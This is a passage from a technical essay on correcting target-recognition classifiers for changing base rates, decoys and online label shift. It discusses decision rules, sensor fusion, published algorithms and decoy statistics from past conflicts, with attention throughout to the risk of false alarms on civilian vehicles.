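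Ralston's thresholds depend only on the costs and the mix, while the likelihood ratios depend only on the sensors. Testers can therefore measure the ratios, intelligence staff can estimate the mix, and commanders can state the costs, without knowing one another's figures. Commanders have the hardest task. *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* (2008) calls the costs of confusing hostile and friendly objects "difficult to quantify", and Ralston expected them to remain partly subjective. Reviewers can at least question a stated cost ratio, though it does not settle whether an attack would be lawful.

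### Abstaining

A rule can also leave an object undecided. One cautious version raises an alarm only if the lowest plausible corrected score is above the threshold, rules out a combat vehicle only if the highest is below it, and otherwise abstains.

Suppose the threshold is 0.923 and the combat share is between 1% and 5%. The object with an original score of 0.90 has a corrected score of at most 0.38, so it raises no alarm under any plausible mix. An object with scores of 0.995 combat, 0.004 civilian and 0.001 decoy has a corrected score between 0.72 and 0.93. That range includes the threshold, and the combat share isn't known precisely enough to tell whether the score exceeds it, so the rule abstains.

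This caution requires very strong evidence. With two classes, an alarm needs a likelihood ratio of 1,188 to be justified even at a combat share of 1%. If alarms this strong catch 70% of combat vehicles, their false positive rate must be below 0.06%. To be 95% confident of that, testers would need to run about 5,100 civilian vehicles through the system without a single such alarm. Without this test, a score of 0.999 is mostly an extrapolation.

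Better knowledge of the mix would resolve some abstentions, but others occur because the image is ambiguous. A rule can allow for those by giving abstention its own penalty. If the penalty for another look is half that for a miss, and the penalty for a false alarm is 12 times that for a miss, looking again minimizes the expected penalty whenever the corrected score is between 0.5 and 0.958.

In *Bayesian multiple-look updating applied to the SHARP ATR system*, Ressler, Williams and colleagues tested a rule of this kind for a US Air Force radar classifier. After each measurement, the system classified the vehicle, rejected it as unknown or requested another measurement. This gave slightly better results than taking a fixed number of measurements, mainly when that number was small. In *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, Laine (2005) set limits on the error rates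 and on the share of objects the system could leave undecided. Performance depended on both limits and on the base rates, so a system that can abstain still needs to be tested on a realistic mix of objects.

### Fixing the false positive rate

A Neyman-Pearson rule doesn't require base rates or a judgment of how much worse one kind of error is than the other. It sets a limit on the false positive rate and detects as many combat vehicles as that limit allows. Testers need only civilian vehicles to check that the rule meets the limit, and under label shift the limit still holds in any mix of combat and civilian vehicles. But it applies only to the average across civilian vehicles. If most of them are cars that rarely trigger an alarm, trucks can trigger alarms at a rate far above the limit. To protect every type, each needs its own limit.

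The rule does not limit the share of alarms that are wrong, which still depends on the base rates. Ralston's four sources could identify 50% of hostile aircraft while calling about 1% of friendly ones hostile. If 90% of aircraft are friendly, about 15% of the "hostile" labels are wrong. If 99% are friendly, about 66% are wrong, although the false positive rate is still about 1%.

Ralston also considered requiring that at most 1% of friendly aircraft be called hostile and at most 1% of hostile aircraft be called friendly. With mediocre sensors, the system then gives no identification much of the time.

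### Minimax and robust rules

When the mix is unknown, another option is to choose the rule whose worst result is least bad. The table compares three rules for the classifier with strong and weak alarms by their total errors per 10,000 objects, again counting a wrong alarm as 12 misses.

| Share of combat vehicles | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise no alarms | 0 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
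| Keep strong alarms only | 120 | 149 | 178 | 264 | 1,848 | 3,000 |
| Keep all alarms | 2,400 | 2,386 | 2,372 | 2,330 | 1,560 | 1,000 |

The loss from any fixed rule changes linearly with the mix, so its worst case is always at one end of the range. A minimax rule has the lowest worst-case loss. Of these three rules, that is keeping all alarms, with a worst-case loss of 2,400. At a combat share of 2%, however, its loss is 13 times that of keeping only the strong alarms. Minimax still favors keeping all alarms because keeping only the strong ones would do badly in a place that contained only combat vehicles.

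The exact minimax solution would keep about two thirds of the weak alarms, chosen at random, and its loss would be about 1,650 whatever the mix. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls such a rule an equalizer rule, and *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts* describes a randomized version that developers can add to an existing neural network. A military reviewer might reasonably object to choosing at random which vehicles to flag.

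Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007), in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*, consider minimax too pessimistic for many uses. In direct marketing, it can amount to assuming that there are no potential customers. They propose minimizing regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best rule for the actual mix. This gives the same rule as minimax if every correct decision has the same loss and any mix is possible, but the rules can differ when the range of mixes is limited. For a combat share between 0.5% and 2%, minimax keeps the strong alarms, because their worst-case loss is 178, compared with 200 for raising none. Minimax regret raises none, because its maximum regret is 22, compared with 84 for keeping the strong alarms.

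Limiting the range of class shares is usually the more important step. If combat vehicles make up between 1% and 5% of objects, keeping only the strong alarms has both the lowest worst-case cost and the lowest regret. *Discrete Box-Constrained Minimax Classifier for Uncertain and Imbalanced Class Proportions* builds such limits into its method. Uncertain costs need separate treatment because, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains, the usual minimax methods rely on class shares adding up to 1, and costs do not add up to 1.

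Distributionally robust rules are chosen for the worst class mix within a set distance of the expected one. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) do this in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* by rescaling a trained network's scores. At a distance of zero, their method optimizes average accuracy for the expected mix. As the distance grows, it approaches a rule that maximizes the lowest per-class accuracy.

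Robustness in this sense can produce more wrong alarms on civilian vehicles unless the decision rule also penalises those alarms more heavily. After correction for a field of mostly civilian vehicles, the classifier makes most of its mistakes on the rare classes, combat vehicles and decoys. The worst nearby mix therefore contains more of both than expected, and preparing for it raises their scores.

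### When the correction raises the score

Near a front line or a military base, combat vehicles may be more common than they were in training. Suppose the field mix is 60% combat vehicles, 20% civilian vehicles and 20% decoys. An object with scores of 0.40 combat, 0.55 civilian and 0.05 decoy then has corrected scores of 0.67, 0.31 and 0.03. Its civilian score was the highest before correction, but a rule that picks the largest corrected score labels it a combat vehicle because of its surroundings.

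With the threshold of 0.923, this object would still raise no alarm. Others would. If combat vehicles are 60% of objects in the two-class example, weak alarms have a corrected score of 0.94 and pass the threshold. Among 6,000 combat and 4,000 civilian vehicles, the results are:

| Rule | Combat vehicles detected | Civilian vehicles flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction (keep all alarms) | 5,400 | 80 | 1,560 |
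| No upward correction (keep strong alarms only) | 4,200 | 4 | 1,848 |

One argument for full correction is accuracy. If the mix is right, two thirds of the objects with a corrected score of 0.67 are combat vehicles, and reporting 0.40 would be as misleading as reporting 0.90 on a civilian road. Full correction also has the lower expected loss, and the 1,200 additional combat vehicles it finds may endanger soldiers and civilians. Context can still affect the decision if the correction is withheld, because operators who know that an armoured unit is nearby may raise an uncorrected score in their heads by an amount that nobody records.

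The objection to full correction is that it lowers the protection of civilians near armed forces. In the example, a civilian vehicle's chance of being flagged rises from 0.1% to 2%, although nothing about the vehicle has changed. Its driver may live in the area or be trying to leave it. The problem is easy to miss if one looks only at the share of alarms that are wrong, which is just 1.5% under full correction. Using a vehicle's surroundings in this way is also hard to reconcile with the legal presumption that, in case of doubt, objects normally used by civilians are civilian.

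Errors in the estimated mix make the objection stronger. If the analyst believes that combat vehicles are 60% of objects when they are really 20%, keeping the weak alarms flags 160 civilian vehicles per 10,000 objects, compared with 8 if the weak alarms are dropped. Only 72% of the weak alarms are right, compared with the 94% implied by the corrected score.

A one-sided rule uses the lower of the original and corrected combat scores, so the correction can only make the system more cautious. It reduces 0.90 to 0.19 on the civilian road but leaves 0.40 unchanged near the base. In the two-class example, with balanced training data, a weak alarm has an original score of 0.91 and stays below the threshold. The rule therefore misses 1,200 more combat vehicles, and the total cost is 18% higher if the estimated mix is right.

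One-sided scores are also no longer probabilities. An analyst who averaged them would underestimate the number of combat vehicles, so the system should store the fully corrected scores separately. The ceiling is also arbitrary because it comes from the training mix. A developer who included more images of combat vehicles would raise it without anyone deciding to accept more risk to civilians. A stated maximum for the base rate, such as one third, would be easier to review.

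Supporters of full correction can reply that giving wrong alarms more weight would have the same effect. In the example, dropping weak alarms at a combat share of 60% gives the lowest expected loss if a wrong alarm counts as at least 16 misses instead of 12. A commander who prefers the one-sided rule could state that higher weight. The disagreement is partly about whether protection for civilians is one consideration to weigh against others or a limit that should not depend on who is nearby, which statistics cannot settle.

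Full correction is reasonable if a high score only sends a sensor for another look, because a wrong upward correction then wastes some time and may lead to a better identification. If the label can contribute to an attack, the one-sided rule seems safer, at least until labelled field data support the high base rate. There appears to be no published test of one-sided correction in target recognition, so its effects on real systems are unknown.

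### Base rates from context

An analyst can set different base rates for different places, times or circumstances. Ralston expected intelligence staff to supply the ratio of hostile to friendly aircraft as part of normal preparation for operations. Ressler and colleagues note that the densities of ground vehicles could provide base rates if known, but are typically unavailable. They gave every class the same prior, including a single class for all unknown vehicles. With eight known types, unknown vehicles had a prior of one in nine, which would be far too low on a civilian road.

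*Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (George, Banerjee and Moore, 2018) shows how much context can contribute when the image is unclear. In an invented missile defence scenario, a sensor identified one warhead and detected another that could equally well be any of three types. The probability that the second warhead was of one particular type rose from 33% to 67% when the model assumed that one fictional country had launched it, and fell to 16% when it assumed another had. The difference between these results came entirely from assumptions about what each country tends to launch.

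Using context in this way is valid if the score does not already include the same information. That condition can easily fail for terrain. Wei and colleagues mention networks that learn to recognize camels by the desert behind them. A target classifier could likewise learn that vehicles among trees are usually military if most woodland images in its training set showed combat vehicles.

Suppose combat vehicles were half of all training images but 80% of those taken in woodland. The network gives an object in a wood a score of 0.80, entirely because of the trees, since the vehicle itself looks equally like either class. In the field, combat vehicles are 5% of the vehicles in woods. If the analyst divides by the overall training share of 50%, the corrected score is 17%. The right answer is 5%, because the image contains no evidence beyond the terrain. Dividing by the training share for woodland,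 80%, gives that result:

0.80/0.20 × 0.20/0.80 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.05/0.95

The analyst therefore needs the training mix for each type of terrain as well as the overall mix. Wei and colleagues make a similar adjustment, using separate class shares for each known attribute, such as sensor type. If the training records do not include terrain, testers can replace the backgrounds in some images and see whether the scores change.

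### Counting the same evidence twice

Earlier sensors create the same risk. In the two-class example, a weak alarm raises the probability of a combat vehicle from 2% to 18%. If the same alarm reaches the analyst by two routes and is counted as two independent observations, the probability rises to 69%. If it is counted three times, the probability reaches 96%, which passes the threshold of 0.923 without any new information.

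Repeated images of one vehicle can have nearly the same effect. Ressler and colleagues say that radar measurements of ground vehicles typically need to be about 0.3 degrees apart in viewing angle to count as independent. In their test, with the system set to classify 90% of known vehicles, Bayesian updating over ten looks mistook 8% of unknown vehicles for known types, while simple averaging mistook 32%. All the vehicles were military, so the test does not show how either method would treat civilian traffic.

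Counting the base rate twice instead makes the combined probability too low. Two independent weak alarms should together give a probability of 69%. If each sensor has already corrected its own score for a base rate of 2%, multiplying the corrected odds gives only 4%.

In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe a process that avoids this error and is based on a draft NATO standard. Each source passes on likelihoods, which contain no base rate. The system multiplies them and applies the base rates once, at the end. It then uses a table of losses to recommend the decision with the lowest expected loss. Stroscher and Schneider built a trial version for a German air defence centre and used simulated and live data, but published no error rates.

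Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the sources' errors are independent for a given type of object. A covered lorry that resembles a missile launcher may fool two radars for the same reason, in which case multiplying their likelihoods counts the same evidence twice. The 2009 edition of the NATO standard *Identification Data Combining Process* has a chapter on dependencies between sources. An evaluator cannot detect double counting from the final score alone, and needs a log that records the base rate and each source's likelihood separately.

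## Following the mix as it changes

The corrections described so far use a single estimate of the field mix, which goes out of date when a military column passes through, a market opens or the sensor moves to another road. Researchers call this problem online label shift. In each round t, the classifier receives a small batch of unlabelled objects, often only one or ten. The base rates p_t(y) may drift or jump from round to round, but p_t(x | y) stays equal to p_train(x | y). The classifier never receives the true labels.

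### Noise and delay in a sliding window

The simplest way to follow a changing mix is to estimate it from a sliding window of the most recent detections, dropping the oldest whenever a new one arrives. Suppose the window holds 500 detections and combat vehicles suddenly fall from 20% of objects to 2%. After 250 more detections, half the window still comes from the old mix, so the estimate is about 11%.

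An object that scores 0.99 on a classifier trained on equal numbers of combat and civilian vehicles has a likelihood ratio of 99. At a base rate of 11%, its corrected score is 0.924, just above the alarm threshold of 0.923 from the earlier example. At 2%, the correct score is 0.67. Objects like this one would keep raising alarms until about 255 detections after the drop. When combat vehicles become more common, the same delay makes the corrected scores too low, and the system misses some of these vehicles.

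A shorter window shows changes in the mix sooner but gives a noisier estimate. The figures in the table are for a classifier with a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate.

| Detections in the window | 95% margin while the share stays at 2% | Detections until the estimate falls below 3% after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.2 points | about 95 |
| 500 | ±1.9 points | about 470 |
| 2,000 | ±0.9 points | about 1,890 |
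| 5,000 | ±0.6 points | about 4,720 |

When the mix changes gradually, the estimate lags by half the length of the window. If the share changes by δ per detection and an estimate from one detection has a standard error of σ, a window of w detections has an expected squared error of

(δw/2)² + σ²/w,

which is smallest at w = (2σ²/δ²)^(1/3). For a steady fall from 20% to 2% over 5,000 detections, the best window holds about 590 detections, and its typical error is still 1.8 percentage points. If the same fall took 100 times as long, the best window would be about 22 times as long. An analyst cannot choose it in advance without knowing how fast the mix will change, and most research on online label shift tries to get around that.

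### Learning from one label at a time

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, showed that applying the inverted confusion matrix to each new object's label gives an unbiased estimate of the mix from that one label. With the classifier above, every alarm gives an estimate of 111% combat vehicles, and every other label gives −2.3%. Neither is a possible proportion, but the estimates average 2% where combat vehicles are 2% of objects.

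The method then estimates how often any given decision rule would be wrong in the current mix:

error = Σ_y p_t(y) × (1 − share of class y that the rule labels correctly)

The shares in brackets come from labelled test data and do not change under label shift. Because the error is a weighted sum of the base rates, an unbiased estimate of the mix gives an unbiased estimate of the error without field labels.

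Online gradient descent uses that estimate to adjust the class weights in the correction formula. After each object, it moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the estimated error. It then replaces them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A simpler alternative, Follow The History, sets the weights to the average of all the estimates so far.

Wu and colleagues tested these methods on 100,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. In most tests, the stream changed between a mix with 55% dogs and one with 55% cats. When the mix alternated regularly, about 11.6% of labels were wrong without adaptation. The best single set of weights, chosen with knowledge of the whole stream, reduced this to 10.2%, and gradient descent did about as well.

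Sliding windows gave both the best and the worst results. When the mix switched every 10,000 photographs, a window of 1,000 cut the error to 7.8%. When it switched every 100 photographs, a window of 100 raised the error to 12.2%, worse than no adaptation. A window as long as each phase is full of the old mix at every switch, and by the time it contains only the new mix, the next switch comes. Traffic that differs between day and night could cause the same problem for a 12-hour window.

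The gains were smaller where the mix changed naturally. On 58,437 computer science papers in order of submission, gradient descent cut the error in assigning subject categories from 27.2% to 25.5%. Using a window of 100 papers instead raised it to 30.1%.

### What a regret guarantee promises

Theorists judge these algorithms by their regret, the extra loss an algorithm accumulates over a whole stream compared with a reference rule. For static regret, the reference is the best fixed rule, while for dynamic regret it is the best rule for each round, so an algorithm can keep dynamic regret low only by following the changes.

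The difference appears in the earlier example of a classifier with strong and weak alarms, where a wrong alarm counts as much as 12 misses. Suppose combat vehicles are 2% of objects on half of the days and 60% on the other half. Keeping only the strong alarms gives a loss of 178 per 10,000 objects on the 2% days and 1,848 on the 60% days, an average of 1,013. This is the best fixed rule, so an algorithm that always used it would have no static regret. Switching to all alarms on the 60% days would lower the average loss to 869.

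Wu and colleagues' guarantee for gradient descent covers static regret. The upper limit on the average excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds, so halving the limit takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the error is a convex function of the weights, which means gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Wu and colleagues found this assumption approximately true in their experiments but did not prove it.

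Neither static nor dynamic regret guarantees cover a single decision. An average excess error of 0.5 percentage points over 100,000 objects is 500 extra errors, which could all occur in the hours after one jump in the mix or all concern one type of truck. The usual measure also weights every error equally, so a false alarm on a civilian vehicle counts the same as labelling a decoy as a civilian vehicle. The comparison rule may itself be unacceptable, for instance if it never raises an alarm.

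### Following changes of unknown speed

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, set out to limit dynamic regret. Their method estimates the current mix from each batch and uses it to weight the average loss on stored labelled examples of each class. Gradient descent then updates the classifier's own parameters instead of a separate set of correction weights. A large step follows jumps quickly but reacts to noise, and the best size depends on the total change in the mix,

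V = Σ_t Σ_y |p_t(y) − p_{t−1}(y)|,

which nobody knows beforehand. A fall in combat vehicles from 20% to 2%, with civilian vehicles making up the difference, adds 0.36 to V.

Their method, ATLAS, runs several copies of the classifier with different step sizes, each twice the one before. For 10,000 rounds, it uses nine copies. After every batch, ATLAS gives more weight to the copies with the lowest estimated loss so far, and it uses the weighted average of all the copies as its classifier. Bai and colleagues prove that the total dynamic regret grows no faster than V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If T grows eightfold and V stays the same, the limit on the average regret per round halves. But if the mix changes by the same amount every round, V grows in proportion to T and the limit does not shrink.

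The table gives error rates on artificial data with 100 objects in each of 10,000 rounds.

| How the mix changed | No adaptation | Average of all past estimates | One step size | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, steady drift | 7.9% | 4.7% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Regular jumps | 7.9% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 4.3% |
| Smooth cycle | 7.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.8% |
| Random jumps | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% | 4.0% |

ATLAS helped most when the mix jumped, but simple averaging worked better when it drifted slowly. An extended version can also use known patterns, such as a regular cycle. Using the pattern reduced the error from 4.3% to 3.4% when the jumps were regular.

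In *Online Label Shift*, Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) separate tracking the mix from correcting the classifier. They treat the estimates from successive batches as noisy measurements of a moving quantity, which makes tracking a regression problem. Their algorithm, FLH-FTL, keeps running averages that began at different times and gives more weight to those that have predicted recent measurements well. The result is roughly an average over a long period while the mix is stable and over a short one after a jump. The ordinary correction formula then adjusts the scores, so the method leaves the tested network unchanged and works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

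The guarantee depends on V and T in the same way, but without the convexity assumption. Baby and colleagues also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The bound on regret weakens as the confusion matrix approaches singularity, and it assumes that the matrix is known exactly. To justify this assumption, the proof limits the number of rounds to the order of the square root of the number of training examples, so four times as many examples would cover only twice as long a period.

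Their test closest to overhead surveillance used EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images of land, with 1,000 rounds of ten images each. When the mix jumped at random, FLH-FTL cut the error from 13% without adaptation to 9.2%, while averaging the whole history gave 10%. Correcting with the true mix gave 3.9%, so FLH-FTL achieved less than half of the improvement that knowing the true mix would have brought.

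Its estimates of the mix had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.27 for averaging the whole history. Even if 0.16 is the sum over all classes, it is equivalent to overestimating one class by 28 percentage points and underestimating another by the same amount. The test used large jumps in the mix, so errors should be smaller when the mix changes less. Still, the result shows a method can improve accuracy without estimating the mix well enough to distinguish 2% combat vehicles from 4%.

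### Updating the features too

All these methods leave most of the network as it was after training. In 2024, Wu and colleagues also updated the layers that extract image features. Their procedure runs one of the existing algorithms on each new batch. Every 100 rounds, it trains the feature layers on the accumulated field images, using a task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated. It then retrains the final layer on the original labelled data and recalibrates the scores.

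On CIFAR-10 with a cyclical mix, this reduced FLH-FTL's error from 12.0% to 7.5%. Updating the features every round gave an error of 11.2% and took 285 minutes instead of about four, because training on ten images at a time is noisy and slow. Updating them every 500 rounds gave an error of 11.7%.

These are large gains, but each feature update, like any retraining, makes the measured confusion matrix out of date. The theoretical guarantee improves only if the new features are better for the field images, which nobody can confirm without labels. In target recognition, it would be safer to treat each one as a new software version and test it before use.

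### Recent methods

The 2025 paper *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* adapts expectation maximization to process one object at a time. The method corrects each new object's scores using the current mix and combines the result with information from the previous object. It then adds imaginary objects from a Dirichlet distribution and rescales the total to get the new mix. A constant c sets the number of imaginary objects. Raising c makes each step smaller, so the estimate changes more slowly but is more accurate.

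The estimates settled after 1,500 to 2,000 objects on photographs in 100 classes and after 10,000 to 11,000 on ImageNet, which has many more classes. On ImageNet with a very uneven mix, the estimate's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true mix was 0.224, compared with 0.180 for the version that could process all the data repeatedly. Each trial used a single, fixed test mix, so the trials did not test how well the method follows a changing one.

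The published formula also underestimates rare classes, because it subtracts one object from every class at each update. Even when the current estimate is correct, the next one will on average be too low for any class with less than an equal share. With three classes and c = 10,000, a correct estimate of 2% combat vehicles would fall to zero after about 220 detections. A developer would have to fix this before using the method on traffic where combat vehicles are rare.

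In a February 2026 paper, Alsulaimawi combined two signals for each new object. The first is the object's corrected score, which depends on the current estimate of the mix. This creates a feedback loop, because an overestimate raises the corrected scores, which then raise the next estimate. The second is the share of the last 100 or so objects with a likelihood ratio above 1. This share dampens the loop because it does not depend on the current estimate, but it has the usual bias of a simple label count.

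When the rare class jumped from 3% to 12% in a simulation, the estimate lagged by 30 to 50 objects. The other tests used tables of medical, biological and financial data with artificial shifts. When the average gap between scores and observed frequencies reached about 0.20, the method did worse than inverting the confusion matrix for a whole batch. The method's regret bound has separate terms for errors in the likelihood ratios and for drift, and both grow in proportion to the number of objects. The average excess loss may therefore stay above zero while the scores are imperfect or the mix keeps changing.

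Following the mix as it changes is still an open problem. In April 2026, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* left streaming data to future work and called current ways of adjusting classifiers to new mixes ineffective and not robust.

### Repeated vehicles and convoys

The guarantee in Baby and colleagues requires the noise in each round to be independent of the noise in other rounds, which is often not the case in surveillance. Suppose the classifier mistakes a parked lorry for a combat vehicle, and that lorry accounts for 50 of the last 500 detections. If combat vehicles are really 2% of the rest, their estimated share rises to about 13%. This raises the corrected score of every other vehicle in the area. One with an original score of 0.99 gets a corrected score of 0.94 instead of 0.67, which is enough to raise an alarm.

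Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. If detections come in groups of m, and the labels within a group have a correlation of ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = number of detections / design effect

If the sensor sees each vehicle ten times and the classifier gives it the same label every time, m = 10 and ρ = 1. The design effect is 10, so 500 detections carry as much information about the mix as 50 independent ones. Convoys can have the same effect even if the sensor sees each vehicle only once. With 20 groups of 25 vehicles and a correlation of 0.375, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.375 = 10. In both cases, the 95% margin around an estimate of 2% grows from about 1.9 to 6 percentage points.

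An evaluator can look for this in the system's records. In batches of 25 independent detections with an alarm rate of 3.76%, the number of alarms should have a variance of about 0.9. If the observed variance between batches is 9, the design effect is about 10. A real change in the mix also raises the variance, so the comparison should cover a period when the evaluator has reason to think the mix was stable.

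*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) includes experiments on dependent streams, in which the class of each photograph influences the class of the next. In some of them the mix also changed, and the adapted classifier still did better than the original when it started from a uniform mix. This is encouraging, but the photographs came from CIFAR-10. Such dependence can also make a sample much less informative about the mix. If each object has a 70% chance of copying the previous object's class and otherwise gets a class at random from the mix, 500 objects are only about as informative as 88 independent ones.

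Counting each vehicle once removes most of the problem with repeats, if the system can recognize a vehicle it has seen before. But this gives the share of vehicles, which may differ from the share of detections. If combat vehicles stay parked in view while civilian cars drive past, combat vehicles will make up a larger share of detections than of vehicles. The analyst therefore has to measure the base rate in the same unit as the decisions it will inform.

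### Small batches and pooled areas

When combat vehicles are 2% of objects, 68% of ten-object batches contain no alarm. A batch with no alarm gives an estimated combat vehicle share of −2.3%, and a batch with one alarm gives 9.1%. Software that sets negative estimates to zero before averaging would arrive at about 3.6% instead of the true 2%. It should average the raw estimates first and then set the result to zero if it is negative.

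Bai and colleagues measured how batch size affects ATLAS. With regular jumps in the mix, the error was 4.3% with 100 objects per round, 4.6% with ten and 6.0% with one. Their classes were probably much more common than combat vehicles are in most traffic, so small batches could increase the error more in the field.

Pooling detections from several areas gives larger batches but can make the mix appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose combat vehicles are 20% of objects in one area and 2% in another. If half the detections come from each area, the pooled share is 11%. If 90% later come from the second area, the pooled share falls to 3.8%, although neither area has changed. A tracking algorithm would treat this as a change in the mix and lower the scores for combat vehicles in the first area, where they are as common as before. Keeping a separate estimate for each area avoids this error, but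 with ten areas and 500 detections a day, each estimate gets only about 50 new detections a day.

### Limits on automatic updates

Each update changes the scores of all later objects, so evaluators should ask how updates are limited. The most direct limit is a cap on how far the estimate can move in one step. Alsulaimawi recommends a cap of 0.01 to 0.05 per object and uses 0.02 in the experiments. This prevents a single object from causing a large jump, but the estimate can still rise from 2% to 20% in nine detections. As printed, the algorithm also moves the estimate by the full 0.02 whenever the new signal differs from it by more than 0.02. For gaps between 0.02 and 0.4, this is larger than the ordinary step, which is only 5% of the gap.

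A useful cap should therefore apply over hours or days and count distinct vehicles. For example, the system might need a person's approval to more than double the prior odds of a combat vehicle in a day. Without approval, a rise from 2% to 20% would then take four days. The prior could be allowed to fall faster, because a lower prior makes alarms on civilian vehicles less likely. The cap would make the system miss more combat vehicles after a real increase, so commanders need to know about it and be able to approve a faster change.

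The system also needs a frozen fallback mix, which people have approved in advance and the software cannot change. It should return to this mix when:

- the effective sample size falls below a set minimum
- the estimate leaves the approved range
- estimates from the confusion matrix and from expectation maximization differ by more than their sampling errors
- the field scores no longer fit any mixture of the scores from testing.

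The fallback can also be a range of mixes, used with the cautious alarm rule from the discussion of abstaining.

Comparing a short window with a long one can reveal a sudden change early. If combat vehicles fall from 20% to 2%, then after 100 detections a 100-detection window gives about 2%, while a 2,000-detection window still gives 19%. The margins of error are about 4 and 2 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The system can then warn the operator and stop using the long window. The margins must allow for the design effect, or every convoy will set off a warning. A warning does not show why the estimate changed, and an opponent could change it deliberately.

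For every update, the log should record the time and area, the number of detections and distinct vehicles, the label counts, and the old and new mix. It should also record the versions of the network and confusion matrix, and any cap, fallback or human approval that applied. With these records and the original scores, a reviewer can recalculate the corrected score an operator saw at any moment.

Before deployment, evaluators can replay recorded detections through the updating software and add a sudden drop, a parked lorry that raises repeated alarms, and a convoy. They should count alarms on civilian vehicles in the worst hour as well as the average over the whole test, because a late update does most of its damage in the hours just after the mix suddenly changes.

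## Decoys and opponents who change the mix

An opponent decides how many decoys there are, where they stand and how closely they resemble real vehicles, whereas civilian traffic changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

These decisions affect different parts of the calculation. The number of decoys sets their base rate. Their location matters because an average over a whole district will be wrong for the one valley that holds most of them. Their resemblance to real vehicles sets the decoy row of the confusion matrix, which label shift assumes is fixed. The example classifier labels decoys as combat vehicles 50% of the time, but testers measured that rate only on the decoys they had. If the classifier labels a more realistic decoy as a combat vehicle 88% of the time, 300 decoys cause 264 false alarms instead of 150.

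Past proportions are also a poorer guide than they are for civilian traffic, because an opponent can do more of whatever worked last month.

### Claimed kills in Iraq and Kosovo

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft searched the Iraqi desert for mobile launchers of Scud ballistic missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, and special forces claimed roughly 20 more. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report (Keaney and Cohen, 1993) found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most, if not all, of the objects hit were decoys, tanker trucks and other things that looked like launchers to infrared sensors and radar.

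They did not rule out that aircraft had destroyed a few launchers, and defenders of the hunt argue that it made launching harder even if it destroyed little. Nobody established how many of the wrecks were decoys and how many were ordinary trucks, although the number of trucks mattered more to the people driving on those roads than the number of launchers.

The counts from Kosovo are more contested. After NATO's 78-day air campaign in 1999, three sets of figures for destroyed Yugoslav equipment became public.

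| Count | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military, June 1999 | about 120 | about 220 | about 450 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Earlier US Air Force inquiry, as Newsweek reported in May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Much of the dispute was about what counts as a confirmed kill. NATO's investigators found only 26 wrecked tanks and self-propelled guns. They accepted other strikes based on cockpit video, satellite images and interviews, and argued that Yugoslav forces had removed damaged vehicles. They attributed only a small number of the claimed tank kills to decoys, while critics suspected many more. A count of wrecks misses removed vehicles, and a video of an explosion may not show whether the target was a real tank. Neither method gives a base rate for decoys in the field, because both cover only the objects that pilots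 chose to attack.

### The decoy share of drones launched at Ukraine

The best public figures on a changing decoy share come from Russia's long-range drone attacks on Ukraine. Russia launches Iranian-designed Shahed-type strike drones, which it calls Geran, together with cheaper decoys such as the Gerbera and the Parodiya, which are meant to distract and exhaust air defences. These figures count launches, so they are not base rates for any particular radar or classifier.

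Since 8 September 2025, Ukrainian officials have published an approximate number of strike drones alongside the total number of drones, and analysts treat the rest as decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) compiles monthly figures for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research organisation. The German Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) gives a share for February 2026, and *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVI* (Welsch, 2026) gives one for April.

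| Month | Drones launched | Decoy share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | about 37% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 35% | Welsch |

Earlier figures are less reliable. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones targeting Ukraine, but there was no official split at the time. Anokhin's figures for the whole of 2025 imply a decoy share of 41%. But the January to August figures are based on an assumed constant 59% share of strike drones, so they cannot show whether the mix changed during those months.

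The decoy share varies widely between attacks, which the monthly averages don't show. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, about 300 of 653 drones were strike drones and the other 54% were decoys. In some small attacks the decoy share was only 20%. If each drone independently had a 40% chance of being a decoy, the standard error of the share among 653 drones would be about 1.9 percentage points. The December share is seven standard errors above 40%, so chance cannot explain it. Anokhin notes that the largest attacks tend to have a higher share of decoys, which suggests that Russian planners choose the mix for each attack.

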